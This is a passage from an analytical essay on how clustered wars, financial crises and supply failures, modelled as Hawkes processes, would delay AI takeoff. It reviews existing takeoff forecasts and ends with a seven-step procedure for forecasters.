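Because wars are rare, another approach is to study more plentiful data, such as news coverage. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (Sornette, 2026) proposes that media organisations monitor news and social media for signs that a region is becoming more vulnerable to shocks. The observatory would measure how much of the attention to a conflict is a reaction to earlier coverage, how polarised opinion has become, and how closely separate topics, such as military threats and oil supply, move together. It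 would describe which crises might follow a particular shock, but would not predict their dates.

The observatory would use the method in *HawkesRank* (Sornette, Luo and Lera, 2026) to find the sources that drive coverage. The method fits a mutually exciting Hawkes process and ranks sources or topics by their current rate of events. Sornette and colleagues tested it on simulations and on emotions in online messages, where it followed activity more closely than fixed rankings did. They did not test it on wars or financial crises.

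The proposal contains no fitted model and no estimates. Its main case is the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Sornette argues that an observatory would have detected closer links between security and energy news beforehand, but he shows no data from those months. He also takes the size of the reaction in oil prices and supply chains as evidence that the world economy was in a critical or even supercritical state. The IMF's forecasts of world growth stayed near 3.1 percent throughout the year, which does not fit that description well.

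News data would provide many more events, but the events would be articles rather than wars or supply failures. A high n for news about the Gulf would mean that articles lead to more articles, which could happen with or without a war. Researchers would still have to show that wars or supply failures become more likely when the n for news rises. The fair test would be to publish the estimates in advance, as earthquake forecasters do. At the historical rate, a decade of forecasts would cover only about five interstate wars.

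## How AI takeoff forecasts treat wars, crises and supply failures

The main quantitative models of AI takeoff contain no wars, financial crises or supply failures, so the question of whether one shock triggers another or both share a cause does not arise in them. They track quantities that grow fairly smoothly, mainly computing power, software and money. Adding a shock would mean changing one of these quantities.

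### Three models without shocks

Tom Davidson built an influential early model in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It measures progress by the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that getting from the first point to the second requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. In his simplest calculation, which ignores any help from AI itself, effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. When he let AI speed up research and the economy and varied the inputs, the median fell to about three years. He personally estimated a 20 percent chance that takeoff would last more than ten years.

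Davidson's short list of limitations includes the lack of data as an input and delays in deployment, but not wars or crises. If a war stopped all growth in spending and in computing power per dollar for two years while software kept doubling every year, effective compute would grow fourfold in that time instead of tenfold. The eight-year takeoff would then end about ten months late.

The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to improve software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this with an equation of the form

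dA/dt ∝ A^(1−a) · E^b

where A is the quality of algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is the computing power used for experiments. The constants a and b are positive, and a larger a means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. If E stops growing for two years and then resumes its old growth, algorithms eventually fall two years behind as well. A chip shortage would therefore slow progress twice, and takeoff could end up to two years late rather than ten months. This version of the equation leaves out research labour, so it may overstate the damage if AI can find better algorithms with the chips that companies already have.

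*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, models the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, AI research and other investment. As AI automates more work, output rises and pays for more AI. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade, so GATE is the closest of these models to a ten-year takeoff.

A supply failure could enter GATE through its adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion of the chip stock disproportionately expensive. Replacing lost chips quickly would therefore cost more than buying them steadily. But the planner in the basic version has perfect foresight, so it would know the date of any war a user added and could stock up on chips beforehand. An optional extension adds uncertainty, but only about how much computing power automation requires. A financial crisis has no obvious place in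 the model, because one planner makes every decision and there are no interest rates, prices or lenders who could panic.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will automate coding and then research. Its model allows growth in computing power and research labour to slow in later years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected such a slowdown in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Both describe a gradual decline in growth rather than a shock.

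*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, clarified that the group was forecasting what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible. It acknowledged that the group's supplementary material had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but that the forecasters hadn't thought much about it and some had assumed the opposite. The latest forecasts, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A war would slow AI without being a deliberate slowdown, so it is unclear whether the forecasts allow for one.

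A forecast can reasonably assume no shocks, as long as readers know it does. Suppose AI has a 60 percent chance of reaching some milestone by a given date without a war, and there is a 10 percent chance of a war that would delay it past that date. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 60, or 54 percent. The AI Futures model can calculate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI, so a user could represent a chip shortage in the same way.

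### The case for including a war over Taiwan

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post that followed the group's December 2025 model, argues that forecasters should say when they leave out a war over Taiwan and estimate how likely one is. In most AI scenarios that include a conflict over Taiwan, the conflict is about AI. In *AI 2027*, for example, China considers a blockade or invasion because the United States has more computing power. But China wanted Taiwan long before it wanted advanced AI, and it might act before either government takes advanced AI seriously.

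The post cites the prediction market Manifold, which gives a 22 percent chance that China invades by the end of 2027 and a 37 percent chance that it does so before 2030. These odds imply that if China has not invaded by the end of 2027, the chance that it will in 2028 or 2029 is 19 percent, or about 10 percent a year.

That seems high. In Clauset's record, a new war between states begins somewhere in the world every 1.91 years, so an invasion of Taiwan alone would account for about a fifth of the worldwide rate. The post's author also thought 22 percent was perhaps a bit too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, cite superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, who gave a 14 percent chance over five years, or about 3 percent a year.

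These figures also depend on what counts as a war. The author doubted that the Manifold questions covered blockades, and *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis*, another forum post, describes a blockade as much more likely than a full invasion. It cites forecasts that put the chance of some kind of Chinese military intervention by 2035 at 20 to 50 percent.

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. It judged such a war unlikely for now. The estimate combines three effects:

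| Effect | Assumption in the war scenario |
|---|---|
| Chip supply | Output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%, and of other goods that use chips by 65% |
| Trade | Trade between the United States and China stops, and US allies and China impose 50% tariffs on each other |
| Finance | Market uncertainty jumps about as much as after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |

This is a common-shock calculation without any triggering. The economists fixed the size of the financial shock in advance, so it does not grow as AI companies run out of chips. They warn that a market crash and a slump in AI investment could add to the cost. But the assumption that production falls as much as chip supply is pessimistic if companies have large stocks.

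The cost to the economy also doesn't measure the delay to AI. The forum post cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, and another that world production of microprocessors could fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. In Davidson's model, the first would set takeoff back and the second could stop it. A commenter objected that the United States had made its chip supply safer since 2022, partly through TSMC's factory in Arizona.

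The 2026 Iran war is a poor guide to the damage because it affected chipmaking less directly. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* describes higher electricity costs in much of Europe and Asia, which have many chip factories and data centres, but not in the United States.

### If takeoff is short or near

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that the post gave a misleading impression of the group's forecasts. The author then added that readers should give the argument less weight if they are confident that the world will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030.

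A shorter takeoff leaves less time for a shock to occur. If the chance of an invasion is 10 percent a year, it rises to 27 percent over a three-year takeoff. If it is 3 percent a year, it rises to 9 percent. Shocks also take time to do damage. If chip deliveries stopped halfway through a one-year takeoff, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and companies might need them for only a few more months.

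The latest forecasts strengthen this reply. In November 2026 all the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues' update thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several others have also moved their forecasts to earlier dates, though many sceptics remain.

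But these dates have moved a lot. The group's December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did. In August 2026, Eli Lifland's median for that milestone was January 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070.

A takeoff that starts soon could also last a long time. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thinks this is unlikely because AI would also speed up chip design and production. In August he therefore capped the time between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts. The cap was two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations, and the rest had no cap.

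Even a small chance of a long takeoff can account for most of the expected shocks. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to a one-year takeoff and a 20 percent chance to a ten-year one. The expected length is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 years, and the ten-year case contributes 2 of those years. If shocks arrive at a constant rate, about 70 percent of the expected shocks would therefore come from the ten-year case.

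### A forecast that multiplies the chances

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do include shocks. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they call transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and arrived at 0.4 percent. Three of the steps are avoiding "derailment" by war, pandemic and depression:

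| Event | How they estimated the risk | Chance of avoiding derailment |
|---|---|---|
| War | 40% chance of a severe war × 75% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline | 70% |
| Pandemic | 5% chance of derailment by a natural pandemic and 5% by an engineered one | 90% |
| Depression | 10% chance of a depression × 50% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline | 95% |

The arithmetic is right, since the three chances multiply to 60 percent and all ten steps to 0.4 percent, but the inputs are much less certain. The depression figure, for example, rests on a single technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of US history. If such depressions arrive as a Poisson process, that record is compatible with a chance anywhere from 0.3 to 43 percent of one in the next 20 years.

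Multiplying does not require the steps to be independent if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. For any three events,

P(avoid all) = P(no war) × P(no pandemic, given no war) × P(no depression, given neither)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe their estimates as conditional in this way, and they adjust for a world on track to AGI, where they expect more wars and engineered pandemics but fewer natural pandemics. They don't appear to adjust for having avoided the other shocks. They took the depression figure from the historical rate, which includes any depressions that followed wars or pandemics, and they list depression as a possible result of a severe pandemic. So a world without a derailing war or pandemic should have a lower risk of depression than the historical average.

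This matters because positive dependence makes the chance of avoiding all the shocks higher than the product of separately estimated chances. For two shocks with probabilities p and q,

P(neither) = 1 − p − q + P(both) = (1 − p)(1 − q) + [P(both) − pq]

The term in square brackets is zero if the shocks are independent and positive if they tend to occur together. In an invented example, a derailing depression has a 12 percent chance if there is a derailing war and a 2 percent chance if there is not. With a 30 percent chance of a derailing war, the overall chance of a derailing depression is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5 percent, the same as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure. Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each shock gives 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5 percent, but the true chance of avoiding both is 0.70 × 0.98, or 68.6 percent.

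With three or more shocks, the same holds if avoiding the earlier ones makes avoiding each later one more likely. If the derailment risks of 30, 10 and 5 percent are each right, the chance of avoiding all three cannot exceed 70 percent, because wars cause derailment 30 percent of the time. Dependence could therefore raise the overall forecast from 0.40 percent to at most 0.47 percent.

So the forecast is low mostly because of its pessimism about the technical steps, not because it neglects dependence between shocks. Some of that pessimism has held up poorly. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI that was not yet transformative would greatly speed up its own development. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

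A deadline also makes shocks look more decisive than they are. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders moved theirs from 2043 to 2100, their estimate of the chance that no war, pandemic or depression would derail AI development rose from 60 to 84 percent, even though the extra 57 years allow more time for such shocks. With that much time, AI development can usually recover from a shock. They also advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the risk of derailment.

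### Does takeoff change the rate of shocks?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that progress in AI will itself make war more likely. This would raise the background rate of war rather than act as a triggering shock, because AI progress doesn't happen on a single date. Takeoff could also strengthen the links between shocks, or help countries recover from them faster.

The best-supported of these effects is a closer link between finance and chip supply. Part of the evidence is Vamvakidis and Wu's figures for debt and circular deals among AI firms. Bloomberg Economics adds that the largest US technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500, and that TSMC's ten largest customers are worth $14 trillion. If chips stopped arriving, companies would find it harder to earn the revenue that investors and lenders expect. These figures are evidence that finance is exposed to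 a chip shortage, but nobody has yet observed such a shortage setting off a financial crisis, and the helium shortage of 2026 did not cause one.

The earlier worked example shows how much such a link could matter. If AI debt raised the average number of financial crises that one supply failure directly triggers from 0.1 to 0.3, and nothing else changed, the long-run rate of financial crises would rise from 0.10 to 0.14 a year. Supply failures would also rise slightly, from 0.150 to 0.158 a year, because financial crises trigger some of them. AI agents that trade or lend could add another link if many of them shared the same faulty model.

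The evidence that AI rivalry makes war more likely is weaker. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a government that sees a rival close to AGI may fear for its economy and military position, and may have little time to respond. No war has yet begun for this reason, and Federle and colleagues found that short-term economic motives have rarely been important in wars between states. But fear of a permanent military disadvantage is a different motive, so their finding may be weak evidence about it.

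Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also make only a small adjustment for AI's effect on the odds of war. Before adjusting for AI, they leaned towards a 30 percent chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a 10 percent chance of a global war. The chance of at least one is 37 percent if the two are independent, and 30 percent if every global war would begin with an attack on Taiwan. Their final figure of 40 percent therefore adds 3 points for AI in the first case and 10 in the second, although they write that they expect the odds of war to "rise substantially".

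A long war in one region could also make a rival more tempted to attack in another, which would be triggering in the strict sense. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a 2026 forum post, imagines a war over Taiwan alongside those in Ukraine and Iran, together with a collapse of the US AI boom. It notes that the United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf during the Iran war. But this is a scenario, and the worldwide record of wars shows no sign of strong triggering.

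Once a war has begun, AI could make its effects spread further, because data centres are valuable targets. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) mentions reports of attacks on data centres in the Gulf linked to US cloud companies, which make this kind of attack plausible. If governments came to see AI as decisive, they might also attack chip factories, but an escalating campaign of that kind remains conjecture.

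AI might also help countries recover by finding substitutes for scarce materials, redesigning chips so that other factories could make them, or speeding up vaccine development. In the earlier example with n = 0.5, if the effect of each shock faded twice as fast and the initial increase stayed the same, n would fall to 0.25 and the average cluster would shrink from 2 shocks to 1.33.

This might not work well for chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that moving production away from Taiwan would take years, because other factories would have no spare capacity and engineers would have to adapt each design to a new manufacturing process. AI could shorten the engineering work, but companies would still have to build factories and install machines. A war that destroyed chip factories early in a takeoff would also slow the development of AI that could help replace them.

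## How clustering changes the risk over a ten-year takeoff

A takeoff forecast that includes shocks needs a shock rate, a takeoff length and a degree of clustering. The values here are all illustrative. Shocks of all kinds average 0.3 a year in total, the takeoff lasts ten years, and the branching ratio n is 0, 1/3 or 1/2. Where delays matter, they follow the exponential kernel and average one year (β = 1). That is twice as long as in earlier examples, because economies at war took years to reach their low point.

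### The number of shocks in a decade

Suppose first that the long-run rate stays at 0.3 a year whatever n is, so that a decade averages three shocks. Background shocks then arrive at 0.3(1 − n) a year, and each one starts a cluster. The expected number of clusters in ten years is θ = 3(1 − n), where θ has nothing to do with the copula parameter of the same name. If there have been no recent shocks and clusters are short compared with ten years, the chance of exactly k shocks is

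P(k) = θ(θ + nk)^(k−1) · e^(−θ−nk) / k!

This is the generalised Poisson distribution, which Consul and Jain introduced in 1973, according to *On the Generalized Poisson Distribution* (2006). At n = 0 it becomes the ordinary Poisson formula. Finner, Kern and Scheer (2014), in *On some compound distributions with Borel summands*, derive it for insurance, where one claim can lead to others. They add up the sizes of a Poisson number of clusters, with each size following the Borel distribution.

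For example, at n = 1/2, θ is 1.5. The decade has exactly two shocks if it has either one cluster of two (a 6.2 percent chance) or two clusters of one (a 9.2 percent chance). The formula gives the total, 15.4 percent.

| Shocks in ten years | n = 0 | n = 1/3 | n = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 13.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 or 2 | 37.3% | 37.9% | 35.7% |
| 3 to 5 | 49.3% | 33.6% | 25.2% |
| 6 or more | 8.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
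| 10 or more (included above) | 0.1% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

All three columns average three shocks. At n = 1/2, clustering makes a shock-free decade more than four times as likely, and a decade with ten or more shocks about fifty times as likely. If shocks cluster, a forecaster should therefore be less worried that a takeoff will meet any shock at all, but more worried about the worst decade in twenty.

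The formula assumes that clusters are short. *On the Cluster Duration Distribution of the Markovian Hawkes Process* (Daw and Goel, 2026) makes this easy to check, because it gives the first exact formula for a cluster's average duration under the exponential kernel. At n = 1/2 and β = 1, the average time from a cluster's first shock to its last is 0.8 years. This counts the 61 percent of clusters that have only one shock, and therefore no duration; the others last two years on average. Most clusters therefore fit well within a decade, but some that start late will continue past its end, so the table slightly overstates the chance of very high counts. At n = 0.9, the average duration would be 3.3 years, and a forecaster would do better to simulate.

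The choice of distribution matters less than the amount of clustering. For earthquake counts, Kagan (2009), in *Statistical Distributions of Earthquake Numbers*, preferred the negative binomial distribution, whose variance can exceed its mean, to the Poisson distribution that seismologists had long assumed. At n = 1/2, the number of shocks in the table has a mean of 3 and a variance of 12. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance gives a 25.0 percent chance of no shocks, 17.8 percent of six or more and 5.6 percent of ten or more, all close to the last column.

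The negative binomial also applies if shocks don't trigger one another but the Poisson rate varies randomly from decade to decade. The table is therefore roughly right for either explanation of clustering, which helps because we often can't tell from the historical record which one is correct. The table could still understate the risk of very high counts. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (Kagan, 2016) found that very high earthquake counts are more common than even the negative binomial predicts. There aren't enough decades of data on wars and crises to run the same test on them.

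### Total rate or background rate

Now suppose that 0.3 a year is the background rate instead. Triggered shocks come on top of it, so the average rises with n.

| Ten years with a background rate of 0.3 | n = 0 | n = 1/3 | n = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of shocks | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 or more | 8.4% | 31.1% | 43.8% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 7.5% | 18.9% |

The chance of a shock-free decade stays at 5 percent because a shock has to happen before it can trigger others. All the other results get worse, and at n = 1/2 the chance of ten or more shocks is three and a half times as high as in the first table.

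Which table applies depends on where the 0.3 came from. The first table applies if it came from counting all the wars, financial crises and supply failures in a historical period, because that count includes shocks triggered by other shocks and so gives the long-run rate. The first table also applies to probabilities of a Chinese attack on Taiwan from prediction markets and superforecasters, since they cover an attack for any reason, including an earlier shock elsewhere.

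The second table applies when the forecaster's starting rate excludes triggered shocks. A historian might list only the crises that began independently, or an expert might estimate how often border disputes, coups and accidents start a crisis when conditions are calm. Both methods give a background rate, and the forecaster still needs to add the shocks that those first crises trigger.

Confusing a list of all shocks with a list of only the independent ones causes large errors. If n = 1/2 and the correct forecast is three shocks in a decade, a forecaster who starts from the complete list and then adds cascades will expect six. One who starts from the independent shocks, at 0.15 a year, and forgets to add the triggered ones will expect only 1.5.

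Earthquake analysts often remove aftershocks from a catalogue so that the remaining earthquakes fit a Poisson process. *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks* (2020) cites a warning that this can significantly underestimate the hazard, because aftershocks also damage buildings. The results also depend on how the aftershocks are removed. In one study of Istanbul that the paper cites, estimates of the strongest shaking differed by up to 20 percent between methods, although in Switzerland the choice often made little difference. Kagan points out that most of these methods rest on ad hoc rules, so two analysts can produce different catalogues from the same data. Historians deciding which financial crises should count as part of an earlier war would face the same problem with far fewer cases, so it is safer to start with a complete list.

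### Shorter and longer takeoffs

A short takeoff leaves less time for clustering to show. The variance-to-mean ratio measures this. It is 1 for a Poisson process and higher when shocks cluster. For a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel, over T years, it is

1 + [n(2 − n)/(1 − n)²] · [1 − (1 − e^(−κT))/(κT)], with κ = β(1 − n)

Here κ is the speed at which a shock's total effect, including the shocks it triggers indirectly, fades. *An exchangeable pair-Hawkes reference model and a cumulant obstruction* (Hernández Ruíz, 2026) derives an equivalent formula while testing whether a Hawkes process can describe collisions between gas particles. The formula applies to a process that has been running for a long time, not one that begins after a known quiet spell.

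| Average delay, with n = 1/2 | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months (β = 2) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| One year (β = 1) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Five years (β = 0.2) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Over a very long period, the variance-to-mean ratio approaches 1/(1 − n)², or 4, for all three delays. A one-year window usually catches only part of a cluster, so the counts are closer to Poisson. With a one-year delay, the number of shocks in a decade has a standard deviation of 3.2, compared with 1.7 for independent shocks.

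The same formula shows why yearly counts give poor estimates of n. The quick estimate from the two-decade example, 1 − √(mean/variance), assumes a window much longer than a cluster. If the true n is 1/2 and the delay averages one year, one-year counts would give an estimate of about 0.22 even with unlimited data, while ten-year counts would give 0.46. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* recommends a window long enough to include most of the correlation between events but short enough to leave many windows. For wars and crises, no window meets both conditions. Forty years of history contain only four ten-year windows, and if those four counts were equal, their variance would be zero and the estimate would be minus infinity.

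### What happened just before the start

The first table assumed no recent shocks. If a shock has just occurred, the next decade will be shock-free only if no new cluster starts and the recent shock doesn't directly trigger any others. At n = 1/2, the chances of these are 22.3 and 60.7 percent, so the chance of a shock-free decade is 13.5 percent. The chance of six or more further shocks rises from 16.8 to 25.4 percent, and the chance of ten or more rises from 5.4 to 9.0 percent.

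The extra shocks come early. A formula in *Differentially Private Learning of Hawkes Processes* (2022) gives the expected number of events from any starting rate. From it, the number of extra shocks to expect within T years of a single shock is

[n/(1 − n)] · (1 − e^(−κT))

At n = 1/2 and β = 1, this is 0.39 within one year, 0.78 within three years and 0.99 within ten. Over three-quarters of the additional risk therefore falls in the first three years of the takeoff.

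The starting point therefore matters most for a short takeoff. The next table gives the chance of at least one shock at n = 1/2.

| Length of takeoff | Independent shocks | Clustered, no recent shock | Clustered, one shock just now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 14% | 37% |
| 3 years | 59% | 36% | 60% |
| 10 years | 95% | 78% | 86% |

In a one-year takeoff, a shock is almost three times as likely after a recent shock as after a quiet spell. In a ten-year takeoff, the two chances differ by only about a tenth. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance to a one-year takeoff and 20 percent to a ten-year one would put the chance of at least one shock at 27 percent after a quiet spell and 47 percent after a recent shock. Assuming that shocks are independent would give 40 percent in both cases.

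Sometimes the forecaster doesn't know whether a shock has happened recently, for example when the takeoff begins at some unknown date in the 2030s, so a cluster that began earlier may still be running. A simple correction is to add the average cluster duration found by Daw and Goel to the length of the takeoff. With background shocks at 0.15 a year, the chance of no shocks in a decade becomes e^(−0.15 × 10.8), or 19.8 percent, which is between the values for a quiet start and a recent shock.

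### From shocks to lost time

How much shocks delay a takeoff depends on how their harms combine when they overlap, so ten shocks in a decade would not necessarily do ten times as much harm as one.

If each shock stops all progress for a year and overlapping time counts only once, progress is stopped at a given moment when at least one shock occurred in the previous year. With independent shocks at 0.3 a year, the chance of this is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent, so a ten-year takeoff loses about 2.6 years. With clustering at n = 1/2, clusters start at a rate of 0.15 a year, and if all the shocks in a cluster strike on the same day, the loss falls to 1.4 years.

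| Pattern of shocks | Years lost in ten | Time needed for ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.6 | 13.5 years |
| Clustered, average delay of one year | 2.1 | 12.6 years |
| Clustered, no delay | 1.4 | 11.6 years |

The times in the last column are longer than ten years plus the loss because a takeoff that needs ten undisrupted years also loses some of the time added by delays to further shocks.

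Under this rule clustering reduces the average harm, because a second shock can't stop activity that the first has already stopped. If each shock instead did a fixed amount of harm, three shocks would do the same total harm together or apart, so clustering wouldn't change the average.

Clustering increases the expected harm if overlapping shocks make each other worse. Suppose that harm grows with the square of cluster size, so that two linked shocks do four times as much harm as one, and three do nine times as much. Three independent shocks then do 3 units of harm, ignoring chance overlaps. At n = 1/2, a decade averages 1.5 clusters. Cluster size has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so its square averages 2² + 4 = 8. The expected harm is therefore 1.5 × 8 = 12 units, four times as much for the same average number of shocks. A unit can't be a year, since 12 lost years don't fit into ten. If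 a single shock means one lost month, clustering raises the expected loss from three months to a year.

Clusters of five or more shocks account for about 65 percent of that expected loss, but 89 percent of decades have no cluster that large, so a government looking back on a typical decade would see little sign of the risk.

### What supply networks suggest about combined harm

No record of wars and crises is long enough to show which rule is right, but researchers have studied similar questions on networks of firms. In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) used tax records to reconstruct Ecuador's supply network, with 86,385 firms and 3.4 million links between buyers and suppliers. They simulated the failure of one firm at a time, let the losses spread to its customers and suppliers, and measured the fall in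 national production. They then simulated two firms failing together and compared the loss with the sum of the losses when each failed alone.

For most pairs of firms, the damage from failing together was close to the sum of the damage from failing separately. In a random sample of two million pairs, combined failure raised the average loss by 0.71 percent, and 0.14 percent of pairs did more than four times the damage of the separate failures. In the most extreme case, two firms whose separate failures would have cut production by a total of 0.36 percent cut it by 94 percent when they failed together, 257 times as much.

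The extreme cases arise when firms lose their substitutes. In Ecuador's seafood industry, the failure of the largest cargo handler cut the industry network's output by 6.5 percent, and the failure of a much smaller one cut it by 0.2 percent. When both failed, output fell by 35 percent, because customers of one could no longer turn to the other. In 17 of the 32 most destructive pairs that Fialkowski and colleagues examined, the two firms belonged to different industries, but their failures damaged the same industry further down the supply chain.

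Other pairs did less damage together than the sum of what each did alone. If a factory needs two inputs and loses half of each, it can still make half its product, the same as if it had lost half of only one. This resembles the first rule, in which overlapping harm counts once.

These results are less reassuring for a takeoff than the average suggests. Two firms picked at random from a whole economy rarely have customers in common, so their combined loss will almost always be close to the sum of their separate losses. Wars, financial crises and supply failures during a takeoff would all affect the same chipmakers and data centres, which makes both overlap and amplification more likely. Fialkowski and colleagues also expect amplification to matter more in wars and natural disasters, which do not hit firms at random. But their model leaves out prices and stocks, and doesn't track how quickly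 firms find new suppliers. They treat the largest losses as an upper bound if cascades unfold slowly enough for firms to adjust.

*Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) simulates the global car industry, with about 77,000 firms, and lets firms search for new suppliers. Each week, a firm that had lost a supplier could approach one possible replacement, and it failed if it ran out of attempts or candidates. The structure of the network largely determined which firms a shock reached, but how easily those firms could replace their lost inputs determined how many failed. A ranking based on network structure alone identified 20 of the 50 suppliers whose failure did the most damage, and one that also took substitutes into account identified 32.

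The size of the cascades depended heavily on what counted as a substitute. In an earlier model, any firm that made at least one product in common with the failed supplier could replace it, which gave the median lost input about 31,000 possible sources. When Rolf and colleagues required the replacement to make a product similar to the lost one, the failure of a major supplier caused cascades four to five times as large. Under other assumptions, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 18. Rolf and colleagues had product data for only 6 percent of the links and estimated the rest, so the exact factor is uncertain, but a model that assumes substitutes are easy to find can miss most of the risk.

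*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) models firms that hold perishable stocks of inputs they can't replace. Above a critical level of stocks, the simulated economy absorbs small random shocks to individual firms. Below it, the same shocks spread until production collapses. If firms can switch suppliers quickly enough and have enough alternatives, the danger of collapse can disappear. The model is theoretical and simplified, but one of its predictions fits French data cited in the paper, which show that firms with low stocks or few alternative suppliers lost more output than others during the Covid-19 pandemic.

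In the helium market of 2026, an earlier surplus made up for about half of the lost supply. A second loss of the same size would have tripled the net shortage, from 15 to 45 percent.

The interval between shocks also matters because, as Schweitzer (2026) argues in *Resilience*, systems tend to break quickly and recover slowly. A second shock can arrive after the first has ended but before firms have rebuilt their stocks. If rebuilding takes a year, a six-month gap between shocks might be no better than a one-day gap.

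In a takeoff, the first rule is probably closer to the truth when shocks hit different things that AI companies need together. If a war halves the supply of chips and a financial crisis halves the money for buying them, companies can still buy about half as many as before. The square rule is closer when shocks remove alternatives to each other or use up the same reserve. Losing chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea together could be much worse than twice the loss of either. The square rule could also fit a financial crisis that left companies without the cash to pay for substitutes.

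At n = 1/2, clusters of more than one shock contain 3.5 shocks on average. If each such cluster delays a takeoff by just under three years, and each isolated shock delays it by one, the average lost time is about 2.6 years in ten, the same as for independent shocks that each stop progress for a year. The evidence from firms suggests that most clusters would delay a takeoff by less than three years and a few by far more. Clustering may therefore lower the average delay while raising the chance of a very long one.

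### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can go through the calculation in seven steps. In the example, the record has twelve shocks in forty years.

1. **Define a shock before counting.** Set a threshold for each kind, and decide when several events count as one. A banking crisis that lasts four years should appear once.

2. **Estimate the rate and note what it includes.** Twelve shocks in forty years give 0.3 a year. If the list includes triggered shocks, this is the long-run rate, and the background rate is 0.3(1 − n). Clustering also makes the rate itself less certain. The standard error is about 0.09 a year if shocks are independent and 0.17 if n is 1/2, so it is worth repeating the later steps with a higher and a lower rate.

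3. **Choose several values of n and of the delay.** A record this short can't determine either of them. Values of 0, 1/3 and 1/2 for n, with average delays of six months, one year and five years, would cover a reasonable range. Where historians know how particular crises began, the forecaster can use their judgements to weight the values.

4. **Set the starting rate.** Laub and colleagues describe a Hawkes process that can start at any rate, which suits a forecast that begins in the middle of history. Each recent shock adds nβe^(−βs) to the background rate, where s is the time since it occurred. At n = 1/2 and β = 1, a war that broke out nine months ago, such as the Iran war in early December 2026, adds 0.24 a year. The starting rate is then 0.39 instead of 0.15, and the chance of a shock-free decade is 17.6 percent instead of 22.3 percent.

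5. **Calculate the number of shocks for several lengths of takeoff.** The generalised Poisson formula works when clusters are much shorter than the takeoff. To allow for recent shocks, add n to θ for a shock that has just happened, or ne^(−βs) for an older one. For a short takeoff, a long delay or a high n, simulate a few thousand histories instead. Then weight the results by the probability of each length.

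6. **Convert shocks into lost time under at least two rules.** In each simulated history, first count overlapping stoppages once. Then run the histories again with extra losses whenever two shocks remove substitutes for each other or draw on the same reserve. A specialist in chip production could help decide which pairs of shocks those are. Let the takeoff run until it has accumulated the progress it needs, so that delays expose it to further shocks.

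7. **Compare with a model that has no triggering.** Let the rate vary from decade to decade instead, with the same average and the same spread of counts. If the two models give similar chances of a bad decade, that part of the forecast does not depend on the cause of clustering. They may still disagree about how much a new war raises the risk in the following year. Publish both answers with a date and a definition of each shock, so that others can check them later.
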